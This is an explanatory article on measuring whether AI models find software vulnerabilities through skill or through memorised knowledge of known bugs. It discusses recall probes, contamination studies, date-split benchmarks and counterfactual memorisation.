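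All 21 were logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic calls these rules invariants. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a simple example. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. Claude wrote a test that drew many samples and checked the sign of each. Some were negative because the calculation lost precision.

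NumPy did not crash when this happened, so a fuzzer watching for crashes would not have detected the bug. Finding it required knowledge of the rule, which Claude applied as a fact of statistics without needing a record of an earlier NumPy bug. A logic bug is also a security flaw when the broken rule protects something, as in "only firmware with a valid signature may run".

### How the researchers scored a find

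The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Nine were in SQLite, eight in image-png (a library for PNG images), and four in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The researchers gave the model the source code from before each fix and withheld the patch.

The model got credit only if it submitted an input for which the patched and unpatched versions gave different results. In the NumPy example, any setting that made the old function return a negative number and the repaired one a positive number would count. The difference in results replaces a crash as the sign of success, and nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation sounds right.

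The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the invariant, but the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a lucky one would also have counted. They scored the inputs only after the run ended, so the model could not use the score to refine them. Luck probably played only a small part, because Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered none of the 21 bugs when it assisted a fuzzer without any hint about the bug. But a model that has read the code will try more unusual cases than a fuzzer does, so some lucky hits are possible.

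Each model had three runs per bug, and a bug counted as found if any run succeeded. This rule raises the score of a model that succeeds only occasionally. A bug that a model finds in 30% of single runs has a 66% chance of counting as found, by the formula used earlier for o3. The scores also don't count useless inputs, so they don't measure how many false reports a maintainer would have to read.

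### Asking about the bugs without the code

In the recall probe, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. They also asked about made-up bugs as a control, since a model may claim to remember any bug that sounds plausible.

Help Net Security reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none of the real bugs. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember the invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and the models after it each recalled at least 8 of the 10 bugs that were public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 newer ones.

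The control can be used to correct for false memories. Suppose a model claims to remember a share *h* of the real bugs and a share *f* of the invented ones. If it also claims to remember unfamiliar real bugs at the rate *f*, the share it truly remembers is about (*h* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). For Sonnet 5, *h* is 3 out of 21, or 14%, and *f* is about the same, so the estimate is roughly zero. One of its three recollections might still be genuine, but together they are not evidence that it remembers any of the bugs.

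Invented bugs are an imperfect control because a model that knows image-png well could reject one for not matching how the library works, without remembering any bug reports. The real bugs from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem and can serve as a second control for the newer models. Even if the one recollection among those 11 bugs was false, the false recollection rate would be only 9%, and a model that claimed to remember 8 of the 10 older bugs would truly remember about 78% of them.

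The sharp drop after 2024 also suggests that the probe picked up real memories. Models guessing from general knowledge of the four projects should have done about as well on the later bugs. Splitting a test by training cutoff also compares older and newer bugs, but it shows only which bugs a model could have seen, while the probe gives some indication of what the model retained.

The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, could not recall any of the bugs. Their training data very probably contained records of some of them, because those bugs had been public for years when Anthropic trained the models.

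### Finds among the remembered and unremembered bugs

Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 15 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the source code without a hint. These included five of the nine bugs that no model had recalled and 10 of the 12 that at least one model had recalled.

| Model | Bugs recalled when asked | Found, of the 9 that no model recalled | Found, of the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
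| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 8 to 11 | 5 | 10 |

Newer models remember more bugs and also find more, so the rise in bugs found from 1 to 15 could come from better memory. The rise from 0 to 5 on the nine unrecalled bugs is stronger evidence that the models have become more skilled at finding bugs.

Mythos 5.2 found 5 of the nine bugs (56%) and 10 of the twelve (83%). If memory caused the whole difference, the model would have found about 7 of the twelve without it. Memory would then account for roughly 3 of its 15 finds, and its overall rate of 71% would overstate its skill on unfamiliar bugs by about 15 percentage points.

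The small number of bugs is one of several reasons not to read the gap that way. If the 15 finds had been spread at random among the 21 bugs, five or fewer would have fallen among the nine about 18% of the time. Finding five of nine is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

The two groups may also differ in difficulty. At least one model recalled all ten of the older bugs, so the group of 12 must consist of those ten and two newer ones. The nine all date from 2025 or 2026. Developers and researchers test programs like SQLite heavily, so a bug that nobody reported until 2025 may be harder to find than one from 2016. But some of the newer bugs may be in newer code, in which case their dates reveal little about their difficulty.

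Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs, yet it also did better on the twelve, finding 33% of them compared with 11% of the nine. That gap of 22 percentage points is not much smaller than Mythos 5.2's gap of 28. If Opus 4.5 had no memory of any of these bugs, its gap must have another cause, such as chance or a difference in difficulty between the two groups. However, Opus 4.5 found only five bugs in total, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

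The grouping is also a problem because a bug belongs to the twelve if any model recalled it, so the twelve include between one and four bugs that Mythos 5.2 itself did not recall. Grouping them this way is a sensible precaution, since a bug that one Claude model remembers was probably in the training data of others too. A false memory may also have put a bug in that group, if one of Sonnet 5's three recollections was of a recent bug. Mythos 5.2's detection rate on the bugs it did not recall could be anything from 45% to 69%, depending on which bugs it recalled.

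### Recognising a bug from its code

Another possible explanation for Opus 4.5's results is that it did remember some of the bugs, but only when it saw the code. Similarly, someone who cannot recite a song's second verse may still notice when a singer gets a word wrong.

*ProgramBench Vetted*, by the benchmark maker Vetto, makes a related point about a test in which an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Even if the original code was in the model's training data, the model may not be able to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. The paper compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to conclude that "B is A".

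The direction of the question could matter in the same way for bugs. A model that learned from the commit that fixed a bug might predict the repaired line when it reads the old file, and detect that the line is missing. The same model might give no useful answer when asked about the bug in words. It would then fail the recall probe but still find the bug with the help of memory, and it would appear to have found the bug by analyzing the code.

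The nine bugs are those that no model remembered when asked these particular questions. Memory could still have helped Mythos 5.2 find some of the five it found, though this is less likely for recent bugs, which have had less time to spread through the training data. It could also be a mistake to credit memory when a model finds a bug it remembers, because the code contains everything the model needs to find the bug by ordinary analysis.

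A stricter probe could show the model the faulty file and ask for details that the code cannot reveal, such as the bug report number or the date of the fix. A correct answer would be strong evidence of memory, but a wrong answer would be much weaker evidence against it, because a model could easily remember the repaired line but not the number. Researchers could also show the function up to the faulty line and see whether the model continues with the repaired version, but a good programmer who had never seen the fix might write the same thing.

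### How much a hint is worth

The researchers also ran the tests with a hint that stated the invariant the bug broke. For these runs, they used Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.2, and compared four methods.

In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always obeys the rule, and a step it can't justify may point to a bug. The other two methods, fuzzing and symbolic execution, rely on conventional tools. In symbolic execution, a program treats the input as an unknown and tries to solve for a value that breaks the rule.

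| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Help Net Security reports that the model, given a symbolic execution tool and the hint, noticed 13 bugs while reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

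The hint added nine finds in code review. That is about three times as many as memory would explain if it caused the whole gap in Mythos 5.2's results. The comparison is rough because it is between two different models, but it shows that a model can gain a great deal from a rule without remembering the bug.

Someone who already knew the bug chose the rule given in the hint. A database engine has to follow a huge number of rules, so being told which one to check removes most of the search. Heelan narrowed the search for o3 in a similar way by choosing the session setup code. When Mythos 5 was told which rule to test, it almost always found an input that broke the rule. Anthropic's researchers describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as the part that remains difficult.

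The size of this effect also makes memory harder to measure. A model that vaguely remembers that image-png once mishandled a certain kind of image has something close to the invariant. It could then find by analysis a bug it would otherwise miss, yet it might fail a recall probe about that bug. But a model could also get the same idea from the published PNG standard, or from class knowledge of how image decoders usually go wrong.

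### The 316 other bugs

While looking for the 21 bugs, the models found 316 others in the same old versions of the four projects. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said that maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and that it was reporting the remaining 127.

Reporting a real bug other than the target did not count towards a model's score, and a model that missed the target may have spent its time on such a bug. Mythos 5.2's score of 15 out of 21 therefore measures how often it found the bugs the researchers had chosen, not what share of all the bugs in the code it found.

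Models may have remembered the 189 known bugs, 60% of the total, just as they may have remembered the original 21. The other 127 are better evidence of discovery because there was probably no public record of them to recall.

However, the researchers used a language model to check the 316 bugs and remove duplicates, and a language model can be wrong about what counts as a bug. In the earlier Python project, Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of 984 reports by Claude Opus 4.1 and judged 56% of them valid. In one report that they sent to maintainers, Claude reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. Claude's objection was reasonable, but the maintainers replied that the function was meant to do this, because of differences between calendars.

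Anthropic's newer models and its checking step should do better than 56%. Even at that rate, about 70 of the 127 bugs would be real, many more than the five found among the nine unrecalled bugs. But nobody knows how many undiscovered bugs the code contained, so we can't calculate a detection rate from the 127.

In a separate round, the researchers searched for undisclosed bugs in other software. Code review revealed a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let it run unverified firmware, and one in macOS that could give a local user full control of the computer. Informal proofs revealed several dozen problems in the compiler for the Rust programming language and more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs can run safely inside the kernel.

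The maintainers of Caliptra and macOS had patched the flaws before Anthropic published its results. Those patches are stronger evidence that the bugs were real than a language model's judgment of the 127.

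## Detection scores when the test flaws were public before training

Anthropic asked its models what they remembered. Most researchers instead compare a model's scores on flaws that were public when it was trained with its scores on other flaws. If it does better on the first group, memory may be the reason. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results, partly because a flaw can be "in the training data" in several ways.

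Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found no detectable advantage for flaws whose CVE numbers appeared in training. They collected 417 Linux kernel flaws, 314 from 2024 or earlier and 103 from 2025, and took the code from before and after each fix. A model saw one piece of code at a time and had to decide whether it was vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

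The researchers then fine-tuned three models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned each model on each of five public datasets of vulnerable and safe functions, making 15 versions. About 60% of the older flaws had a CVE number that also appeared in at least one dataset. If fine-tuning had taught the models those flaws, their accuracy should have improved more on those flaws than on the rest.

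The models showed no consistent advantage on the overlapping flaws. After fine-tuning on the LineVul dataset, Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 percentage points on the overlapping flaws and 36.0 on the others. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both groups. Only Llama 3.1 showed a slight advantage for overlap, as it hardly changed on the overlapping flaws and got worse on the others.

### The same CVE number on different functions

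Training and test sets can share a CVE number without sharing any functions. Suppose a patch adds a missing check to one function and also tidies up two functions that call it. A dataset built automatically from patches may label all three with the flaw's CVE number. The training set might then contain only the two callers, while the test set contains the function that lacked the check.

Zibaeirad and Vieira found this kind of mismatch in LineVul and MegaVul. For all eight overlapping CVEs they verified in LineVul, the vulnerable function was only in the test set, so the models had trained only on safe code. In MegaVul, a CVE number often belonged to a different function in a different part of the kernel. Under the same CVE numbers, functions labelled safe also outnumbered vulnerable ones by about 51 to 1.

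Zibaeirad and Vieira also report that 88 of the 281 overlapping samples were labeled with the wrong CWE type, although their table lists 84. They estimate that 84% of the samples gave the models nothing useful to remember.

The paper's counts don't support that estimate, which combines the 88 mislabelled samples with all 49 from LineVul. Since 11 of the LineVul samples are also mislabelled, the total is 88 + 49 − 11 = 126, or 45% of 281. Even with no overlap, it would be only 49%. A wrong CWE type is also a fairly mild defect here, because a model can still learn that a function is vulnerable from a use-after-free labelled as a buffer overflow. The mismatches help to explain the result, but the models could still have learned something from perhaps half of the samples.

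### What fine-tuning cannot show about pretraining

The worry about recall mostly concerns pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and code. Zibaeirad and Vieira controlled only the fine-tuning. Their "clean" flaws were missing from a fine-tuning dataset, but both these and the overlapping flaws may have been in the original model's pretraining data. The comparison therefore measures what fine-tuning added to any recall from pretraining.

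Each fine-tuning example here was also just a piece of code with a label, whereas in pretraining a model may read the advisory, the commit with its explanation and several discussions of the same flaw. Zibaeirad and Vieira also used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the models may have retained less than they would from full training.

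Their comparison of older and newer flaws is more informative about pretraining. The eight models they tested without fine-tuning averaged 44.3% on the older flaws and 44.7% on those from 2025. (The averages are below 50% because refusals counted as errors.) If these models had useful memories of the older flaws, they should have scored higher on those.

However, none of the eight models could do the task reliably, and the best scored 52.1%. DeepSeek-R1 called nearly everything vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini called nearly everything safe, so memory could have had little effect on their answers. Qwen3-4B's large gains came mainly from answering more often, since fine-tuning on LineVul raised the share of older samples on which it gave a verdict from 37% to 96%. A change that large would make a small effect of memory hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that can find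 flaws reliably.

### A deliberate leak raised the score

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Chasing Shadows* by putting part of the test into the fine-tuning data. They measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate *D* with precision *P*, the share of a model's reports that are correct: F1 = 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*). Leaking 20% of the test raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly with larger leaks.

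That is a large effect for one fifth of the test. If the whole gain came from the leaked items, the rise on those items would be very roughly 0.4 to 0.5, since F1 is not a simple average. Some of the gain may have come from the rest of the test, because extra examples can help a model there too.

The two experiments are compatible because Evertz and colleagues leaked the exact test items with their answers, whereas Zibaeirad and Vieira studied shared CVE numbers, which often belonged to different code. Pretraining probably falls between the two, since it may include the exact function before and after the fix, but seldom as a test question with an answer attached.

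Researchers can check for exact overlap between test samples and a model's training data if that data is open to inspection. *VulKey* (2026) describes such a check for a repair tool built on StarCoder, a model whose developers provide a way to search its training data. Only 13 of 435 test samples overlapped, and the tool repaired two of them correctly, so even if memory produced both repairs, it added less than half a percentage point to the score. This is good evidence about copied code, but the search might miss an edited copy or an article describing the flaw. Outsiders cannot run this check on most commercial models.

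### Dividing a test by date

Researchers who lack access to a model's training data usually split the test at the model's training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026), a collection of about 30,600 Java methods (functions) linked to 1,740 CVEs, has this split built in. Szolnoki and Antal tested eight models on a sample of 200 methods and calculated each model's F1 on the full sample and on the methods linked to CVEs published after that model's cutoff.

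| Model | Training cutoff | F1, all CVEs | F1, later CVEs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

Remembering known flaws should make the scores in the last column lower, but three of these four models scored higher there. Of the other four models, three also scored higher and one scored the same. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws may be harder to detect. They also write that the four strongest models all improved, but their table shows a lower score for DeepSeek-v3.

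The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. About 41% of the full test set is later than Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff, which would be 82 of the 200 methods. If 17% of those are vulnerable, as in the whole collection, the last column is based on about 14 vulnerable methods for that model. Getting one or two more of them right would account for the improvement. The "all" column also includes the later flaws, so comparing the two columns understates any difference between old and new flaws.

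A fall in the score after the cutoff would be just as hard to interpret, because the later items may also be harder. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) gives an example from a different task, writing tests for Python programs. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on problems from after its cutoff of October 2023, but so did three models with cutoffs later than the entire dataset, which could have seen all the problems. The later problems were longer, with an average path through the program of 289 statements instead of 220. Vulnerability researchers could easily check whether their later items are harder by testing a model with a cutoff later than their whole dataset.

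*VULPO* (2025) describes a test on 31 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, all patched after the training cutoff of every model tested. The models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark, with the researchers' own model ahead. This makes it less likely that memory explains its lead, but the ranking can't show whether all the models' scores fell by a similar amount.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tested a fine-tuned GPT-4 on flaws from 2024 and 2025. With worked examples in the prompt, the model reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning or examples. A good score on later flaws shows that a model can detect flaws that weren't in its training data, but not how much higher it would score on flaws it has memorized.

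### Lower scores on unfamiliar projects

Some studies find that models do clearly worse on newer flaws. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), models did worse at repairing CVEs published after the models' release. Qwen3-Coder took an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on these, up from 6.4 on earlier CVEs. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 on one earlier CVE, but on a later one it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time.

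The researchers examined the logs and concluded that the models knew the older projects better and could navigate them faster. They think the models may not have memorised the patches. This resembles Big Sleep's familiarity with SQLite. Such knowledge is more specific than knowledge of bug classes, but it is not recall of a known bug. It does inflate the score if readers use it to predict how the model will do on private code.

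Szolnoki and Antal found even larger drops for small models they fine-tuned themselves. They split the data into training and test sets in several ways: at random, by project (so that no project appeared in both sets), by date, and by CWE type (so that whole families of types appeared only in the test set).

| Model | Random | New projects | Later flaws | New CWE families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
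| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | not reported |

All four scores fell when the test projects were not in the training data. A random split can put methods from the same project, including near-copies, in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by learning coding patterns specific to those projects. CodeBERT scored zero because it labeled every method safe.

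The last column comes closest to removing class knowledge. UniXcoder's score fell less when the kind of mistake was new than when the project was new, while GraphCodeBERT's fell more. DeepSeek-Coder did almost as well on later flaws as on the random split but very badly on new projects, so a model's dependence on familiar projects can go undetected when the data is split by date. Small differences between the columns are unreliable because the test sets differ in content.

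These models are far smaller than the ones that found the bugs in FreeBSD and Ghostscript, and may rely more on superficial patterns. The figures are still a good reason to check whether a test's later flaws come from the same projects as its earlier ones.

### What remains after a cutoff

If the dates are right, a model cannot recall a test flaw that was made public after its training cutoff. The model still has what it learned about the bug class, the project and older variants.

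A model may detect a flaw published after its training because it remembers a similar older one. FreeBSD's Kerberos-related flaw got its CVE number in 2026, so it would count as a later flaw for a model trained in 2025. But a model that remembered MIT's 2007 advisory about a similar flaw could get this item right, and the researchers would record a success on unseen data. To remove such cases, someone would have to search older flaws for close matches to every test item.

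The dates can also be wrong. JavaVulBench uses the CVE's publication date, which can come after the public fix, so the patch date, which VULPO uses, is safer. Zibaeirad and Vieira selected their newer flaws by CVE year and had to infer Qwen3's cutoff from its release date. They estimated that it fell between late 2024 and early 2025, so Qwen3 may have seen some of the flaws counted as new.

In *OpenAnt*, a paper about their company's tool for finding vulnerabilities, Korda and Evron (2026) propose dropping benchmarks and judging tools by the previously unknown flaws they find in real software. They cite an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which models passed leaked items up to 4.9 times as often as others. But new discoveries don't give a detection rate, and a newly discovered flaw can still closely repeat an old one, as the FreeBSD flaw does.

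### Guessing from a filename

Korda and Evron also point out that some tests include the answer, so a model doesn't need to have memorized it. In the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial examples, filenames begin with labels such as `CWE89_SQL_Injection`. A model can get the kind of flaw to report from the filename.

The OWASP Benchmark is a set of 2,740 small Java programs with numbered names such as `BenchmarkTest00171`. To check for memorised answers, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave three models only a program's name and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. Since 51.6% of the programs are vulnerable, answering "vulnerable" every time would have matched the best score.

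This is strong evidence that the models had not memorised a list of names and answers. It does not show whether they would recognise the code, which is how a model would more likely remember a real bug. Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 agent logs for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found no statement of having seen the test. This adds little evidence, because a model can use a memory without mentioning it.

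For a third check, Xiong and Zhang used five C and C++ projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests. Developers had fixed a flaw in each project 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff, and Xiong and Zhang ran a code scanner on the code from just before the fix. An agent using that model then sorted the scanner's alerts into real problems and false alarms. It identified 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 correct alerts.

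The agent evidently did not need published answers to do this well. But the researchers sampled alerts at random from each project, so the alerts may not concern the flaw that the developers fixed. Much of the code could be years older than the cutoff and familiar to the model. The result is also not directly comparable with the earlier Java tests, because the language and kinds of alert differ.

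### Safe code beside vulnerable code

A test can also expose crude recall by including safe code that a model might associate with a known flaw. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) does this with 26 Python applications whose developers made them vulnerable on purpose, mostly for teaching. The benchmark has 676 flaws and 120 traps, pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. One trap passes a user's input to a database through a library function that makes the input harmless.

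Pellew and Raza, who work for a company that sells a scanner, concede that the applications were probably in the models' training data. They argue that remembering that a file contains flaws does not help a model leave the safe parts alone. That is true of a vague memory, but a model that remembered a published walkthrough could know which lines were the intended flaws and so avoid many of the traps. Several of the applications are well-known exercises, and the benchmark's format allows a published walkthrough as evidence for a label.

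The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found about half of the flaws, and 78.5% of its reports were correct. The other 21.5% includes every kind of false report, so it doesn't show how often the model fell into the traps.

Pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version is a stricter test. A model that recognises a function as "the one with the bug" will flag both versions, as some small models did with the FreeBSD function. One measure in *From Lab to Reality* (2025) counts a CVE as detected if the model flags at least one of its vulnerable functions. A model that flags everything would score perfectly, so the study also checks whether the model can tell the two versions apart. This check still does not rule out recall, because a model may have memorised both the faulty code and the fix.

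### Models that cite the wrong flaw

Memory can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts read four models' explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a function with a use-after-free bug and its repaired version. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known CVE, in 44% of its answers, and the experts judged 61% of those claims false. GPT-5.5 cited outside knowledge in 2% of its answers, and the other two models never did.

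In one case, Sonnet 5 called both versions of a kernel function vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count this as an error because they class that CVE as a reference-counting mistake, not a use-after-free. A reference-counting mistake can cause a use-after-free, so the model may have recalled a real flaw and applied it to the wrong version of the code. Citing known flaws did not make Sonnet 5 more accurate overall, as it was right 59% of the time, about the same as the two GPT models.

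This fits Anthropic's recall probe, in which Sonnet 5 claimed to remember invented bugs about as often as real ones. A test that only compares average scores could miss this behaviour, because correct memories might raise the score by about as much as false ones lower it.

Hu and colleagues also checked for contamination in a larger experiment with 851 pairs, including 269 they had newly collected from after the models' training. They found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors between the new pairs and the rest, but gave no figures. That rate is also a poor indicator of recall, because errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones, differing by at most five percentage points for any type of error. If recall had corrected many wrong verdicts, the error rate might hardly have changed.

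### Renaming and transplanting known flaws

A more direct test would keep the flaw but rename the functions and variables and remove the comments, so that the program does the same thing but looks less like the published version. If a model finds the flaw in the original program but misses it in the altered one, it may have relied on recognising the text.

Renaming may also remove useful information. Replacing `free_user` with `f17`, for example, hides what the function does. Researchers could account for this by also renaming functions in code whose flaws became public after the training cutoff. Suppose renaming lowers the detection rate from 60% to 45% on flaws from before the cutoff, and from 50% to 42% on flaws from after it. The model cannot have remembered the later flaws, so the 8-point drop is an estimate of how much harder renaming makes the code to read. The other 7 points of the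 drop on the older flaws would estimate the effect of memory. This assumes that detection depends equally on informative names in both groups.

Transplanting moves a known mistake into a different codebase. PatchBench does something similar for repair, but within a single project. A transplant into another project would also remove any advantage a model gets from familiarity with the original project, which renaming only partly does. The repaired version should be transplanted too, since a model might otherwise find the flaw just by noticing code that looks out of place.

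A model that passes this test has shown that it can apply its knowledge to code it has not seen. It could still have started from a memory of the original flaw, as a person does in variant analysis. A failure is as hard to interpret as it is with renaming, and running the same test on later flaws would again help.

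## Where the cases put the line between recall and class knowledge

Tests based on renaming and transplanting would measure, across many bugs, how much a model depends on familiar text. But most of the public argument has been about single discoveries, and an earlier flaw could have helped much more with some than with others. The table lists the main cases, starting with those where the earlier flaw is closest to the one the model dealt with.

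| Case | Known flaw and who knew it | Route to the model | Distance between the flaws | Work left to do | As a discovery | As a measure of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, 21 logic bugs | The test bugs themselves, all public | Weights, for the bugs it remembered | None | All of it, for a bug the model did not remember | Nothing new among the 21 | Best for the 5 finds among 9 bugs that no model recalled |
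| Sonnet 4.5, bluemonday | An earlier appearance of the bug, public | An old commit that the agent opened | Almost none | Copy the repair | Nothing new | Weak evidence that the agent can devise a repair |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD | The 2007 Kerberos overflow, public | Possibly weights, possibly a repaired copy in the source code | Nearly the same lines, inherited | Notice the missing check and confirm that no other code blocks long credentials | New, in every supported version | Unclear, because the route is unknown and the flaw is simple |
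| Opus 4.6, Ghostscript | A missing check in font code, public | An old commit that the agent opened | The same check, missing from another call | Choose the commit, find the call, build a file that causes a crash | New | Good for projects with a record of past fixes |
| o3, ksmbd logoff | A Kerberos login flaw, known to the tester, and older logoff races, public | The tester's choice of code and bug class, possibly weights | The same object freed too early, in another handler | Work out how two connections could collide | New, and the tester had missed it | Moderate, with many false reports |
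| Big Sleep, SQLite | A query-planner fix, public | Prompt | A different mistake in a related feature | Find the code, the mistake and a query that triggers it | New, fixed before release | Good for one well-known program, with an unknown number of failed runs |

In four of the six cases, the flaw found was new. One of these flaws was in a function nearly identical to one with an earlier bug, while another was a mistake unrelated to the earlier bug. Whether a flaw is new is therefore a poor guide to how much an earlier bug could have helped in finding it.

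Similarity is also an imperfect guide. FreeBSD's function is nearly a copy of MIT's, but using the old flaw required someone to think of comparing two separate projects, whereas Ghostscript's old fix was in the project's own history.

The evidence is also thinnest where people disagree most, because nobody knows whether memory played any part in the FreeBSD or ksmbd finds.

### Comparing models trained with and without a record

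Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed that a model has memorized a training example if it usually gets the example right when trained with it and usually gets it wrong when retrained without it. This definition does not depend on how alike two bugs look.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to language models:

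mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) when *S* contains *x*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) when *S* does not contain *x*]

Here *S* is a random selection from the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* is that model's score on *x*. E is the average over many selections and training runs, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorized if the difference is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

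For a vulnerability, the training record is usually an advisory or a patch, and the test item is the code where the model has to find the flaw. Zhang and colleagues call a training record's effect on a different item "counterfactual influence" and calculate it with the same subtraction.

Suppose a developer could train many models, some with the records of two flaws and some without, then give all the models the faulty code. The detection rates below are invented.

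| | Trained with the records | Trained without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 90% | 15% | 75 points |
| Flaw B | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Assuming that the records never make a model worse, models without them would miss flaw A in 75 of every 90 cases where they now find it, or 83%, compared with only 6% for flaw B. A model may remember flaw B well enough to cite its CVE number, but it rarely needs that memory to find the flaw. An ordinary test gives only the first column, where the two flaws look like equally good evidence of skill.

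A recall probe like the one Anthropic used on the 21 logic bugs can show that a model can recall a bug, but not whether finding the bug depended on that recall. The counterfactual comparison shows this dependence only on average, so the model might have made any particular find of flaw A without recalling it.

### Why outsiders can rarely make this comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was missing from about 300 of the models, so they could reuse the same 400 for every document. The models were tiny by current standards, with about 112 million parameters.

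Outside researchers can't directly test whether Mythos Preview needed the Kerberos advisory, because they have neither its training data nor the means to train it even once. Anthropic has both, but would need many full training runs. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the ranking of documents began to settle at about 96 models. Small models would take much less compute to train, but they might not find difficult flaws whether or not the record was in their training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the same definition and proposes a more efficient measure, which reflects how much compute the direct comparison takes.

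Leaving out random documents also works badly for famous bugs, because they have many records. If a flaw appears in 10 separate documents, the chance that a random quarter of the data contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Of 400 models each trained on a random quarter, only about 23 would have had no record of the flaw. With 20 documents, only about one would.

A test that removes a single record can miss memorization if the training data contains near-duplicates of it. Zhang and colleagues found that among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39), because a model trained without one copy had often seen another. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about image recognition, where two very similar pictures can both score low even if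 the model has memorized them.

### Removing one record or a whole class

To test for recall of the Kerberos flaw, a developer would therefore have to remove every record of it: MIT's advisory, the patch, the CERT/CC note and any discussion elsewhere. Removing every record of stack overflows would answer a different question. These detection rates for the FreeBSD flaw are again invented:

| Removed from the training data | Detection rate |
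|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| MIT's advisory only | 89% |
| Every record of the Kerberos flaw | 75% |
| Every record of any stack overflow | 20% |

In this example, recall of the Kerberos flaw adds 15 points, and the rest of what the model learned about stack overflows adds another 55. A developer who removed only the advisory would see a one-point drop and wrongly conclude that memory hardly mattered.

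The last row would be very hard to produce. The developer would have to remove textbooks, course notes, thousands of fixes and perhaps much of the ordinary C code that checks lengths to prevent this mistake from the training data. The model would probably then be worse at reading C in general, so the fall in its score would overstate the value of knowing the bug class.

Sometimes a model has seen only one record of a class. In Feldman's theoretical model, data contains many rare kinds of example, and a learner may be unable to handle a rare kind until it has seen an example of it. One example is not enough to determine whether others like it will appear, so the learner does best by memorizing it in case they do. In one calculation, with 50,000 kinds of widely varying frequency and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them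 has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best possible.

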